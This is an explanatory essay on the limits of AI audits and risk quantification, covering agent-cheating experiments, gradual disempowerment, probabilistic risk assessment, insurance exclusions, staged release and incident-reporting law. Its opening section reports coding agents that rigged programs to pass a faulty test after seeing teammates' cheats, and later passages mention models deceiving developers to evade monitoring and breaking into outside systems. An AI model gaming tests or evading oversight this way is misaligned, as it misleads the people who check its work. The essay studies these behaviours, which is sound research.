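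Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for instance by making its program return the wrong answer for that test's input.

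Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Some agents worked alone, while others could open a file of their teammates' programs, usually with a label showing whether each had passed an automatic check. What the agents saw made a great difference:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted by the automatic check | 94% |
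| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Agents probably took the accepted label as permission, since they often cited it in their written reasoning. But the file also showed them a method that worked, which may be why many copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. When Vaid added a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheat had led to a penalty, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96 to 68 percent, so most still copied the cheat even after reading that it had been caught.

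Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and could see six neighbours' latest programs, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12 percent. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

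An auditor who tested Luna alone with the ordinary instructions would have reported a fairly minor fault. But when Vaid told solitary agents that the system accepted any program that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do so. An auditor who copied the instructions from real use might therefore have found the problem with a single agent. Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

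The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The breach at Hugging Face involved some of the same conditions, including impossible exercises and agents that could exchange messages, but this doesn't show that the agents copied one another.

Now that Vaid has described the effect, auditors can test for it by giving agents access to one another's graded work. Testing every combination of products would be harder, because a hundred AI products can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and no single company is responsible for how they interact.

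People and institutions also adapt to a technology. If applicants write their job applications with chatbots, employers may trust written applications less and rely more on personal contacts, which would favour people who already know someone at the company. An auditor could examine the chatbot and the employer's ranking tool and find no fault in either. People also keep finding new uses for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 as a research preview, and people soon asked it for medical advice and treated it as a companion.

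### A gradual loss of human influence

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a much larger effect of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each company has a reason to replace its staff, and its competitors have to follow. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Companies that no longer need workers can also use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect people.

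All of this could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Each replacement could be sensible for the company that made it, and each product could pass its audit, while people as a whole lost the ability to change course. Political scientists have made a related argument about states that live on oil revenue, some of which have little need for their citizens' consent. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, shows that this outcome isn't inevitable.

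The argument is open to good objections. Retired people do little paid work but have a lot of political influence because they keep their votes and property, though both depend on powerful people continuing to respect the law. AI systems that serve their users faithfully could also warn them of what was happening and help them organise, but this would help only if ordinary people could afford good systems and act together on the advice. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown how strong it would be, and a slow loss of influence might not provide a clear test until late.

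People have now foreseen this danger and described it in detail. It would still fall outside an ordinary product audit, because no single additional AI customer-service agent makes the difference. Somebody would have to track the whole economy, for example by measuring how much of a government's revenue still comes from people's work.

### Warnings that people ignored

Many technologies did harm that somebody had predicted. The European Environment Agency found many cases in which people ignored early warnings, and even "loud and late" ones, or assessed the hazard too narrowly. It also found cases in which regulators failed to prevent harm that nobody had foreseen, and sometimes nobody could have foreseen it.

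Asbestos involved both a neglected warning and an unforeseen harm. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999. Yet the European Environment Agency treats mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, as a surprise until 1959. The Agency points out that because the disease takes decades to appear, many future deaths were already unavoidable before anyone could have acted to stop further exposure.

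Before Midgley worked on refrigerants, he developed leaded petrol at General Motors, and its dangers were foreseeable. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, several workers died making the additive in 1924, and public-health experts protested the following year. The United States did not complete its ban on leaded petrol for cars until 1996. Robert Kehoe, one of the scientists whom Sayers and colleagues thanked for advice on the refrigerant tests, spent decades defending leaded petrol for the industry. More independent experts might have prevented much of the harm from lead, but they would probably have approved CFCs.

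These histories can make foresight look easier than it was. The Agency studied hazards that turned out to be real, so the early warnings in its cases usually proved correct. Most new technologies attract warnings, and the mistaken ones are easy to forget. So even when somebody predicted a harm, a sensible regulator might not have believed them at the time. The Agency acknowledges that too much precaution also does harm, because society loses useful inventions and lines of research.

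Auditors can do much more about ignored warnings than about unforeseen harms. They can ask staff, users and outside researchers what worries them, then report how the company responded to each concern. This would have revealed the worries about sycophancy at OpenAI in April 2025, but the same questions at Frigidaire in 1930 would have revealed nothing about the ozone layer.

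## Which risks cannot be given a number in advance?

After someone has thought of a possible harm, an auditor may still have to judge how likely it is. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to weigh the probability of a catastrophe against a model's benefits, and an insurer needs a probability to set a fair premium. Economists and philosophers have argued for a century about whether every event has a probability that a reasonable person could use.

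### Knight and Keynes

The American economist Frank Knight thought that many events cannot be given a probability in advance. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics. A fire insurer cannot tell whether a particular house will burn down, but can predict roughly how many of 100,000 houses will. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with similar ones. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty.

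John Maynard Keynes treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he did not count roulette as uncertain, and considered life expectancy slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. But he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for the prospect of a European war or the date when a new invention would become obsolete.

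Keynes thought people would still act as though they had the numbers, mainly by assuming that the future would resemble the present, trusting existing opinion and copying one another. An auditor could easily do the same by relying on a product's past record, a customary benchmark and other auditors' ratings. Keynes warned that judgements formed this way can change suddenly and violently.

Knight also conceded that when someone faces a single uncertain choice, it makes no practical difference whether the probability is measurable, because the person forms an estimate and acts on it anyway. He added that few choices are isolated, since good and bad luck partly cancel out over a lifetime, but he made an exception for decisions that put a person's life or whole fortune at stake. A catastrophe caused by AI would be a similar exception for a whole society.

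### The reply from betting

The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, treated a probability as a person's degree of belief, which shows in the bets the person would accept. On their view, a single event can have a probability even without a group of similar instances.

Suppose an auditor would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a chatbot causes a death next year, and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Somebody could sell the auditor both tickets for $1.10, and the auditor would get back exactly $1 whatever happened. If the two prices added up to less than $1, an auditor willing to sell at those prices would also be sure to lose. The only way to avoid a guaranteed loss is to have prices that obey the rules of probability:

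P(death) + P(no death) = 1

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended this idea to choices in general. He proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules acts as though they assigned a probability to every event and chose whatever gave the best average result. On this view, managers who release a model have acted as though a disaster were unlikely enough to accept, even if they never wrote down a number.

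But consistency doesn't make a number accurate. An auditor who puts the chance of a death at 0.1 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent can both be consistent. Savage also meant his theory only for "small worlds", in which a person can consider every relevant possibility in advance. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son, quotes Savage's admission that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" in this way. Considering every possibility is much harder for a product that millions of people use for whatever they like.

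### Opinions that nobody can check

Both sides can be right, because a number can express what an auditor believes even if nobody else can check it. Forecasters can test a 30 percent chance of rain by counting how often it rains on days with that forecast, but an auditor who estimates the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe has no similar way to test the estimate.

Suppose one auditor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year and another puts it at 1 in a million. Even a century without a catastrophe would barely help decide between them, because the probability of that outcome is about 90 percent (0.999¹⁰⁰) under the first estimate and about 99.99 percent under the second. Yet if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the first estimate implies an average loss of $1 billion a year and the second only $1 million.

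*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the best practical case for using imprecise and contested probabilities. It argues that people have to work with them when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the fatal launch in 1986 without any large statistical trials to draw on. The argument is right, although the engineers could examine damaged seals from earlier flights, which is better evidence than anyone has about some AI risks. A regulator therefore has good reason to use a rough number, but an auditor who reports one should make clear whose judgement it is so that readers don't mistake it for a measurement.

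### Ranges instead of single numbers

Sometimes the evidence supports a range of probabilities better than any single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

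If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference implies that r is greater than b. The second implies that b + y is greater than r + y, and therefore that b is greater than r. No single set of probabilities allows both, but a set of ranges can explain them:

| Bet | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |

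In both cases people choose the bet with known odds. Another explanation, offered by critics, is that people suspect anyone who offers them a bet of knowing something they don't. An auditor might reasonably suspect the same of a company that has chosen which evidence to show.

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to settle a decision. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of a $1 billion accident at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per year, which makes the average loss between $100,000 and $10 million a year. A safeguard that would prevent the accident for $50,000 a year is worth buying anywhere in that range, and one that costs $20 million a year is not worth buying on these grounds. If the safeguard costs $1 million a year, the decision depends on where in the range the chance lies, and an auditor who gave a single number would hide this. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the range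 that the evidence supports may be so wide that it settles few decisions.

### Outcomes missing from the list

Even a very wide range can only be given for an outcome someone has thought of. Unawareness means not having thought of a possible outcome at all, so it is missing from the list of risks. The chemists who tested a CFC refrigerant in 1930 could not have assigned any probability to the destruction of the ozone layer, because the possibility had not occurred to them. Knight briefly acknowledged occurrences so "revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that he hardly considered it an error of judgement to miss them.

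An auditor cannot estimate the harm from an unforeseen outcome or design a test for it, because nobody knows whether it would be a nuisance or a catastrophe. Adding "something else happens" to the list of possible outcomes and giving it a probability makes the probabilities add up to 1, but *The probability of green cheese*, an essay on the reasoning website Meaningness, objects that this means pretending to have a complete list.

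History could provide a rough figure for the chance of a surprise. Knight noticed that even true uncertainties show some regularity when people group them. If 5 of 100 comparable products had caused a kind of serious harm that nobody had listed, 5 percent would be a sensible starting point for the next product. But some surprises take decades to discover, so the count would probably be too low. General-purpose AI models also have few comparable predecessors.

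### How engineers build a number

Engineers have long had to estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened. Their main method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks an accident into smaller events that are common enough to count. The best-known early example is the Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed in 1975 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The method has five main steps:

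1. The analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each one happens.
2. They draw an "event tree" for each starting event, which branches wherever a safety system could either work or fail.
3. They draw a "fault tree" for each safety system, working backwards from its failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Maintenance records show how often pumps and valves fail.
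4. They multiply the probabilities along each path through the event tree.
5. They estimate the harm at the end of each path and combine the results.

For one path, the calculation might be:

accident frequency = frequency of pipe breaks × P(cooling fails after a break) × P(containment fails after both)

The frequency of a reactor accident can be estimated without waiting for one to happen, by multiplying the frequency of the first failure by the probability of each later one. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, cooling then fails 1 time in 100 and containment 1 time in 10, the accident will happen about once in a million years.

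Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures gives too low a risk if the analysts overlook a shared cause. Suppose each of two pumps fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a power cut that stops both, both will fail about 1 time in 900. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire in electrical cables that disabled several safety systems at once.

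The study put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later, a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Commission. The panel supported the method and wanted regulators to use it more. But the panel could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low, and was certain that the study had understated its margin of error. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

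In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a stuck valve let coolant escape and operators misread what was happening. The 1975 study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, so it was a better guide to what could go wrong than to how often. By the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 15,000 years, and five had melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 3,000 years of operation. This rate supports the panel's doubts about the margin of error, though it doesn't refute the 1975 figure, because many of those reactors had other designs.

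Auditors of AI models have no equivalent of a nuclear plant's maintenance records. A valve fails at much the same rate in many plants, but nobody has a table of how often models deceive their users or slip past a filter, and any such table would soon be out of date. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) therefore expects early AI risk models to rely heavily on expert judgement. It notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement, although reactor experts can start from decades of records.

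### The chance that the argument is wrong

A risk assessment gives the probability of an accident only if the assessment itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the overall chance. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million. The total is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the total would hardly change if the report had put the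 chance at zero.

In their own example, Ord and colleagues set the chance of catastrophe given a flaw at 1 in 1,000, which gives just over one in a million. The tenfold difference between these results shows how much depends on a number nobody can measure. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny probability isn't credible than for producing a better estimate.

The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors.

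To help reviewers find mistakes, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In predicting whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is gravity, the model includes the choice of which planets to take into account, and the calculations follow from both. If T, M and C mean that each part is good enough for the purpose, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

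If each part is 99 percent likely to be good enough, the whole argument is only about 97 percent likely to be.

One objection, that a mistake could just as easily have made the original estimate too high, holds for moderate estimates, but for those the correction hardly matters. If an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, it is probably too low, because almost any other figure would be higher. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that with such a small number, the chance that the estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimated chance of disaster.

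Any argument may be flawed, but Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only one time in a million. Physicists had a second argument for the collider's safety, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in nature for billions of years. A second audit of an AI model helps much less if it uses the same test set and the same AI grader as the first, since a flaw in either could affect both audits.

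### Putting numbers on AI-assisted cybercrime

The most detailed attempt so far to apply these methods to AI concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The two lead authors work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Each model estimates the yearly damage from one kind of attack:

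expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an example with invented numbers, 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI doubled the number of groups and raised their success rate to 7.5 percent, the annual damage would triple to $60 million.

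The researchers first used past cases and reports on known criminals to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. To get the chance of success, they divided each attack into the steps it requires and multiplied together the chances of completing each step once the previous one had succeeded. They then asked experts how every factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular problems in two benchmarks, one of 40 hacking puzzles and one of 40 real software flaws. The forecasts therefore depend on an AI model's test scores, which an auditor can measure. But neither benchmark tests the ability to trick people, which many real attacks require.

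The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Even this one model required about 50 estimates from each expert. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them.

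The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI model became more capable. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their views were unusual, as they perhaps should. The correlation between the two was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. One expert seems to have overlooked the starting figure and gave an estimate three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

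To cover the other attacks, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. On the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in places more than ten times the AI's. If each of four numbers could be off by a factor of three, their product could be off by a factor of 81, or typically about nine if the errors are independent.

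According to the models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage from seven of the nine kinds of attack. Expected damage fell for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by the most capable states. These decreases may be partly an artefact, because Claude often gave narrower ranges than the ones it started from, and narrowing a range that includes a few very costly attacks can lower the average.

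Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that critics could identify which factor they dispute, which is harder with a verdict such as "moderate risk". This seems a good use for the method, and an auditor could also use it to find which safeguard would reduce the estimate most. But if a verifier had to certify that total risk was below a legal limit, the result could depend on which group of experts they consulted.

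### Five obstacles to a number

Different AI risks are hard to quantify for different reasons, and some of the obstacles are easier to remove than others:

| Obstacle | Example | Can more work remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data so far | How often a new medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose | Usually |
| Adversaries who adapt | Criminals using a model to attack hospitals | Partly, and for a short time |
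| No comparable cases | A model escaping its developer's control and killing many people | Partly |
| Dependence on future knowledge | Someone combining a published model with a later invention | No, but shorter forecasts suffer less from it |
| An outcome nobody has conceived | None can be given in advance | Only for one outcome at a time |

Testing solves the ordinary problem of too little data. If the test questions resemble real ones, an auditor can estimate an upper limit on the chatbot's error rate before release. The auditor can refine that estimate after release by checking a sample of real answers, but the developer has to allow enough time for this before replacing the model.

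Past data is less useful for predicting attacks than mechanical failures, because attackers study safeguards and look for ways round them. If a company blocks the method used in 90 percent of attacks, successful attacks will probably fall by less than 90 percent, because some attackers will switch to another method. An auditor can still measure how long a skilled team needs to get past a model's safeguards, which is useful even without an estimate of how many criminals will try.

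When there are no comparable cases, analysts can look for near misses. The models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 provide some evidence about the early steps of a much worse accident. The later steps remain guesswork, and the most obvious source of better data would be observing several catastrophes. Some outcomes, such as people gradually losing control of their governments and economies to AI, might happen only once.

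Popper's argument about future knowledge matters more the further ahead an auditor has to look. An audit of a hosted model might need to stay accurate only until the next audit, a few months later. But once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, so an auditor would have to consider what people might do with them many years later. Recurring audits therefore help much less with irreversible decisions.

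An auditor can start collecting evidence about an unforeseen outcome as soon as somebody thinks of it. But nobody can establish that the list of possible outcomes is complete, so the obstacle remains for the list as a whole.

### What insurers refuse to cover

Insurers offer a practical test of whether a risk can be given a number, because they lose money if their estimates are too low. Many are now excluding AI from general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims for injury and damage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for them. According to Carrier Management (2026), one of the exclusions removes cover for bodily injury, property damage,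 and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.

Insurers' interest in excluding AI has grown quickly. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin says state regulators are receiving more requests to use Verisk's exclusions. LaPorte (2026) reports in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that regulators have approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among the companies with approval, though they don't have to add the exclusion to every policy.

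Some exclusions are very broad. The insurer Berkley calls its version "absolute", and Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog, notes that the exclusion's definition of AI could include software that companies used for years before generative AI. An insurer that excludes both chatbots and decades-old prediction software has probably not tried to estimate the risk of each.

Insurers still cover many AI losses. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says a cyber or property policy may cover the losses when a logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain. Some insurers also sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018 the German company Munich Re has offered policies that pay out if an AI product performs worse than its developer promised. An insurer can test repeatedly for this kind of failure, so the main obstacle to pricing it is a shortage of data.

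Insurers also exclude risks that are large and correlated, so an exclusion doesn't prove that a risk can't be given a number. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 one-year policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, they will total about $100 million a year and will rarely be more than $20 million above or below that. But if all the customers use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, each year has a 99 percent chance of no claims and a 1 percent chance of $10 billion in claims. The probability of each claim and the average annual loss are the same in both cases, but in the second case a single failure could bankrupt the insurer.

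Standard American home insurance policies also exclude floods, although engineers have estimated flood risks for much of the country, because one flood can damage thousands of houses at once. Insurers may exclude a risk from a general policy to sell separate cover for it. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are moving away from "silent AI" cover, in which policies covered AI losses without mentioning AI and so perhaps without charging for them. AI exclusions are therefore weak evidence about which AI risks nobody can quantify. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers regard AI risks as too broad, which could mean that the risks are hard to quantify or that one event could cause many losses at once.

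Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, and to require explicit AI cover from the frontier companies they buy from. This would make insurers state which risks they will accept and at what price, but an insurer can set a price without a well-founded probability. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London insured a commercial satellite in 1965, when there was very little history to go on. An insurer with so little data can charge a large margin for its ignorance and limit what it will pay. If the limit is $10 million, the insurer doesn't need to estimate how far the losses could exceed it.

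## What can cover the risks that audits leave out?

Auditors look for harms that somebody has already imagined. Other safeguards need less imagination, because they respond to harm once it appears or restrict a technology before anyone knows exactly what it might do. Engineers, drug regulators and courts have used most of them for decades, and each has its own gaps:

| Measure | What people must know in advance | When it takes effect | Harms it still misses |
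|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible decisions | How to undo the decision | Once someone notices the harm | Damage done before the reversal |
| Staged release | Which signs of trouble to watch for | During the early stages | Slow harms, and those that appear only at full scale |
| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident | Days to years after the first cases | Common misfortunes that nobody connects with the product |
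| Liability | Who will have to pay | Years later as compensation, sooner as a deterrent | Harms too large for anyone to pay for |
| Capability limits | How to measure capability, and where to stop | Before the harm | Harms from models below the limit |

### Keeping a way back

Collingridge, who observed that a technology's harms tend to become clear only once it is hard to change, did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to assume that they would make mistakes and to choose options whose mistakes they could notice quickly and correct cheaply. A rough formula shows why this helps:

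total harm ≈ harm per day × (days to notice it + days to undo the decision)

Organizations can shorten either delay without predicting the harm. OpenAI could start withdrawing its sycophantic update within days because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can keep enough radiologists to manage without the software, but then gives up part of the saving that made it attractive.

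The effects of a decision can remain after it is reversed. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Although less than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers crashed, airlines cancelled thousands of flights because so many large organisations relied on the same product. Customers can reduce this danger by using two suppliers, but that costs more, and two AI models may still fail on the same inputs.

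### Releasing a product in stages

CrowdStrike promised afterwards to send such updates to a small group of computers first. Many software companies already did this. A fault caught in that group harms far fewer computers than one sent to every customer at once.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and an update contains a fault that seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. If everyone gets the update at once, it harms about 1,000 people in the first week. If the developer gives it to 0.1 percent of users in the first week and 1 percent in the second, it harms about 11 people over the two weeks. If the developer recognises the problem from those 11 cases, it can stop the rollout.

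The same caution delays the benefits when an update is good. Suppose an update would prevent 500 serious harms a week if everyone had it. If it reached 0.1 percent of users in the first week, 1 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third, about 1,440 of the 1,500 preventable harms would still happen. A company should therefore release a repair for a known danger faster than a new ability, even though it can't always be sure that the repair is harmless.

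OpenAI tried a slower version of this in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and watched for misuse. It reported no strong evidence of any, which could mean that the caution was unnecessary or that misuse was hard to see.

A staged release works only if someone measures the right thing. OpenAI's small trial of its sycophantic update missed the problem because it measured what users liked. A staged release can also miss attackers who wait until a product is widely used, and harms that appear only when many people or agents are involved. A few thousand spray cans would not have damaged the ozone layer noticeably, and Vaid's agents rarely cheated until they could see one another's work.

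### What the Vioxx case shows about rare and common harms

New medicines go through a staged release much stricter than any in software. Companies usually try a drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then a few thousand, and regulators keep monitoring it after approval. The painkiller Vioxx went through all these stages and still did great harm.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Merck's drug Vioxx in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, which showed no increase in heart attacks. By the rule of three, a side effect that never appeared among 5,000 patients could still affect about 1 in 1,700. About 20 million Americans eventually took Vioxx, so such a side effect could have harmed 12,000 of them.

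Heart attacks were harder to link to Vioxx, because many people have them anyway. Researchers had to show that patients had more heart attacks on the drug than they would have had without it, which takes a comparison group and a lot of time.

The first strong sign that Vioxx might harm the heart came in 2000, from a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck had designed it to find out whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen, and it was. But 0.4 percent of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. Nobody in the trial had taken a placebo, so the results could not show whether this explained the difference. The FDA added information about the risk to the drug's label in 2002, and sales continued.

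The answer came from a trial meant to show that Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Of 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a clot, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo, or 1.50 cases per 100 patients per year against 0.78. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

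At those rates, earlier trials could easily have missed the danger. If 2,500 people took Vioxx for three months and another 2,500 took a placebo, researchers would expect about nine cases in the Vioxx group and five in the placebo group, a gap that chance alone often produces.

Doctors' reports were little help either, because a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to blame a painkiller. Doctors did link the sedative thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies in 1961, because such defects were otherwise very rare.

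The same difference matters for AI, because users will report a chatbot that does something bizarre, but no single report will reveal that a chatbot slightly raises the number of people who become depressed or drop out of college. A developer could find out by giving a new feature to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves, but it would have to follow them for months and collect private information about them. Congress took a related approach to medicines in 2007, when it let the FDA require further studies after approval and ordered the agency to build a system for searching health records. Even a good system may be too slow for AI, because a developer could replace a model several times in five years, which is how long Vioxx was on sale.

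### Which AI incidents must companies report?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all include incident reporting rules, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the report must briefly describe the incident and state whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

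Only four kinds of event count:

- Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, by copying or altering them for example, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

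As in the FRONTIER Act, a risk is "catastrophic" only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Goyal and colleagues noted that the rules therefore did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test and caused no known injuries.

The exception for tests has a sensible purpose, since developers provoke deception deliberately and a regulator doesn't need a report each time. But in the incidents of 2026, tests affected real systems. The requirement that someone be killed or injured is harder to defend. It came from late amendments, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, and it means a thief could copy the weights of a very dangerous model without triggering the rule until somebody got hurt.

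Even people with a stake in California's AI safety law want it to do more. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote it, considers its failure to cover the OpenAI attack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law after the attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

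Near misses are valuable because they happen more often than disasters. Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens once in ten years on average, and 100 near misses happen in the same period. A regulator who hears only about disasters will wait ten years on average for the first lesson, while one who hears about near misses will wait about five weeks. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of such incidents from pilots and air-traffic controllers since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, so they have a reason to come forward.

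A wider definition would create more work, because somebody must read the reports and separate the serious ones from the trivial. A company that searches hard for incidents will have more to report than one that doesn't, so a harsh regulator could discourage searching. And developers can report only what they notice, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to discover some of their models' break-ins in 2026.

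### Making the company pay afterwards

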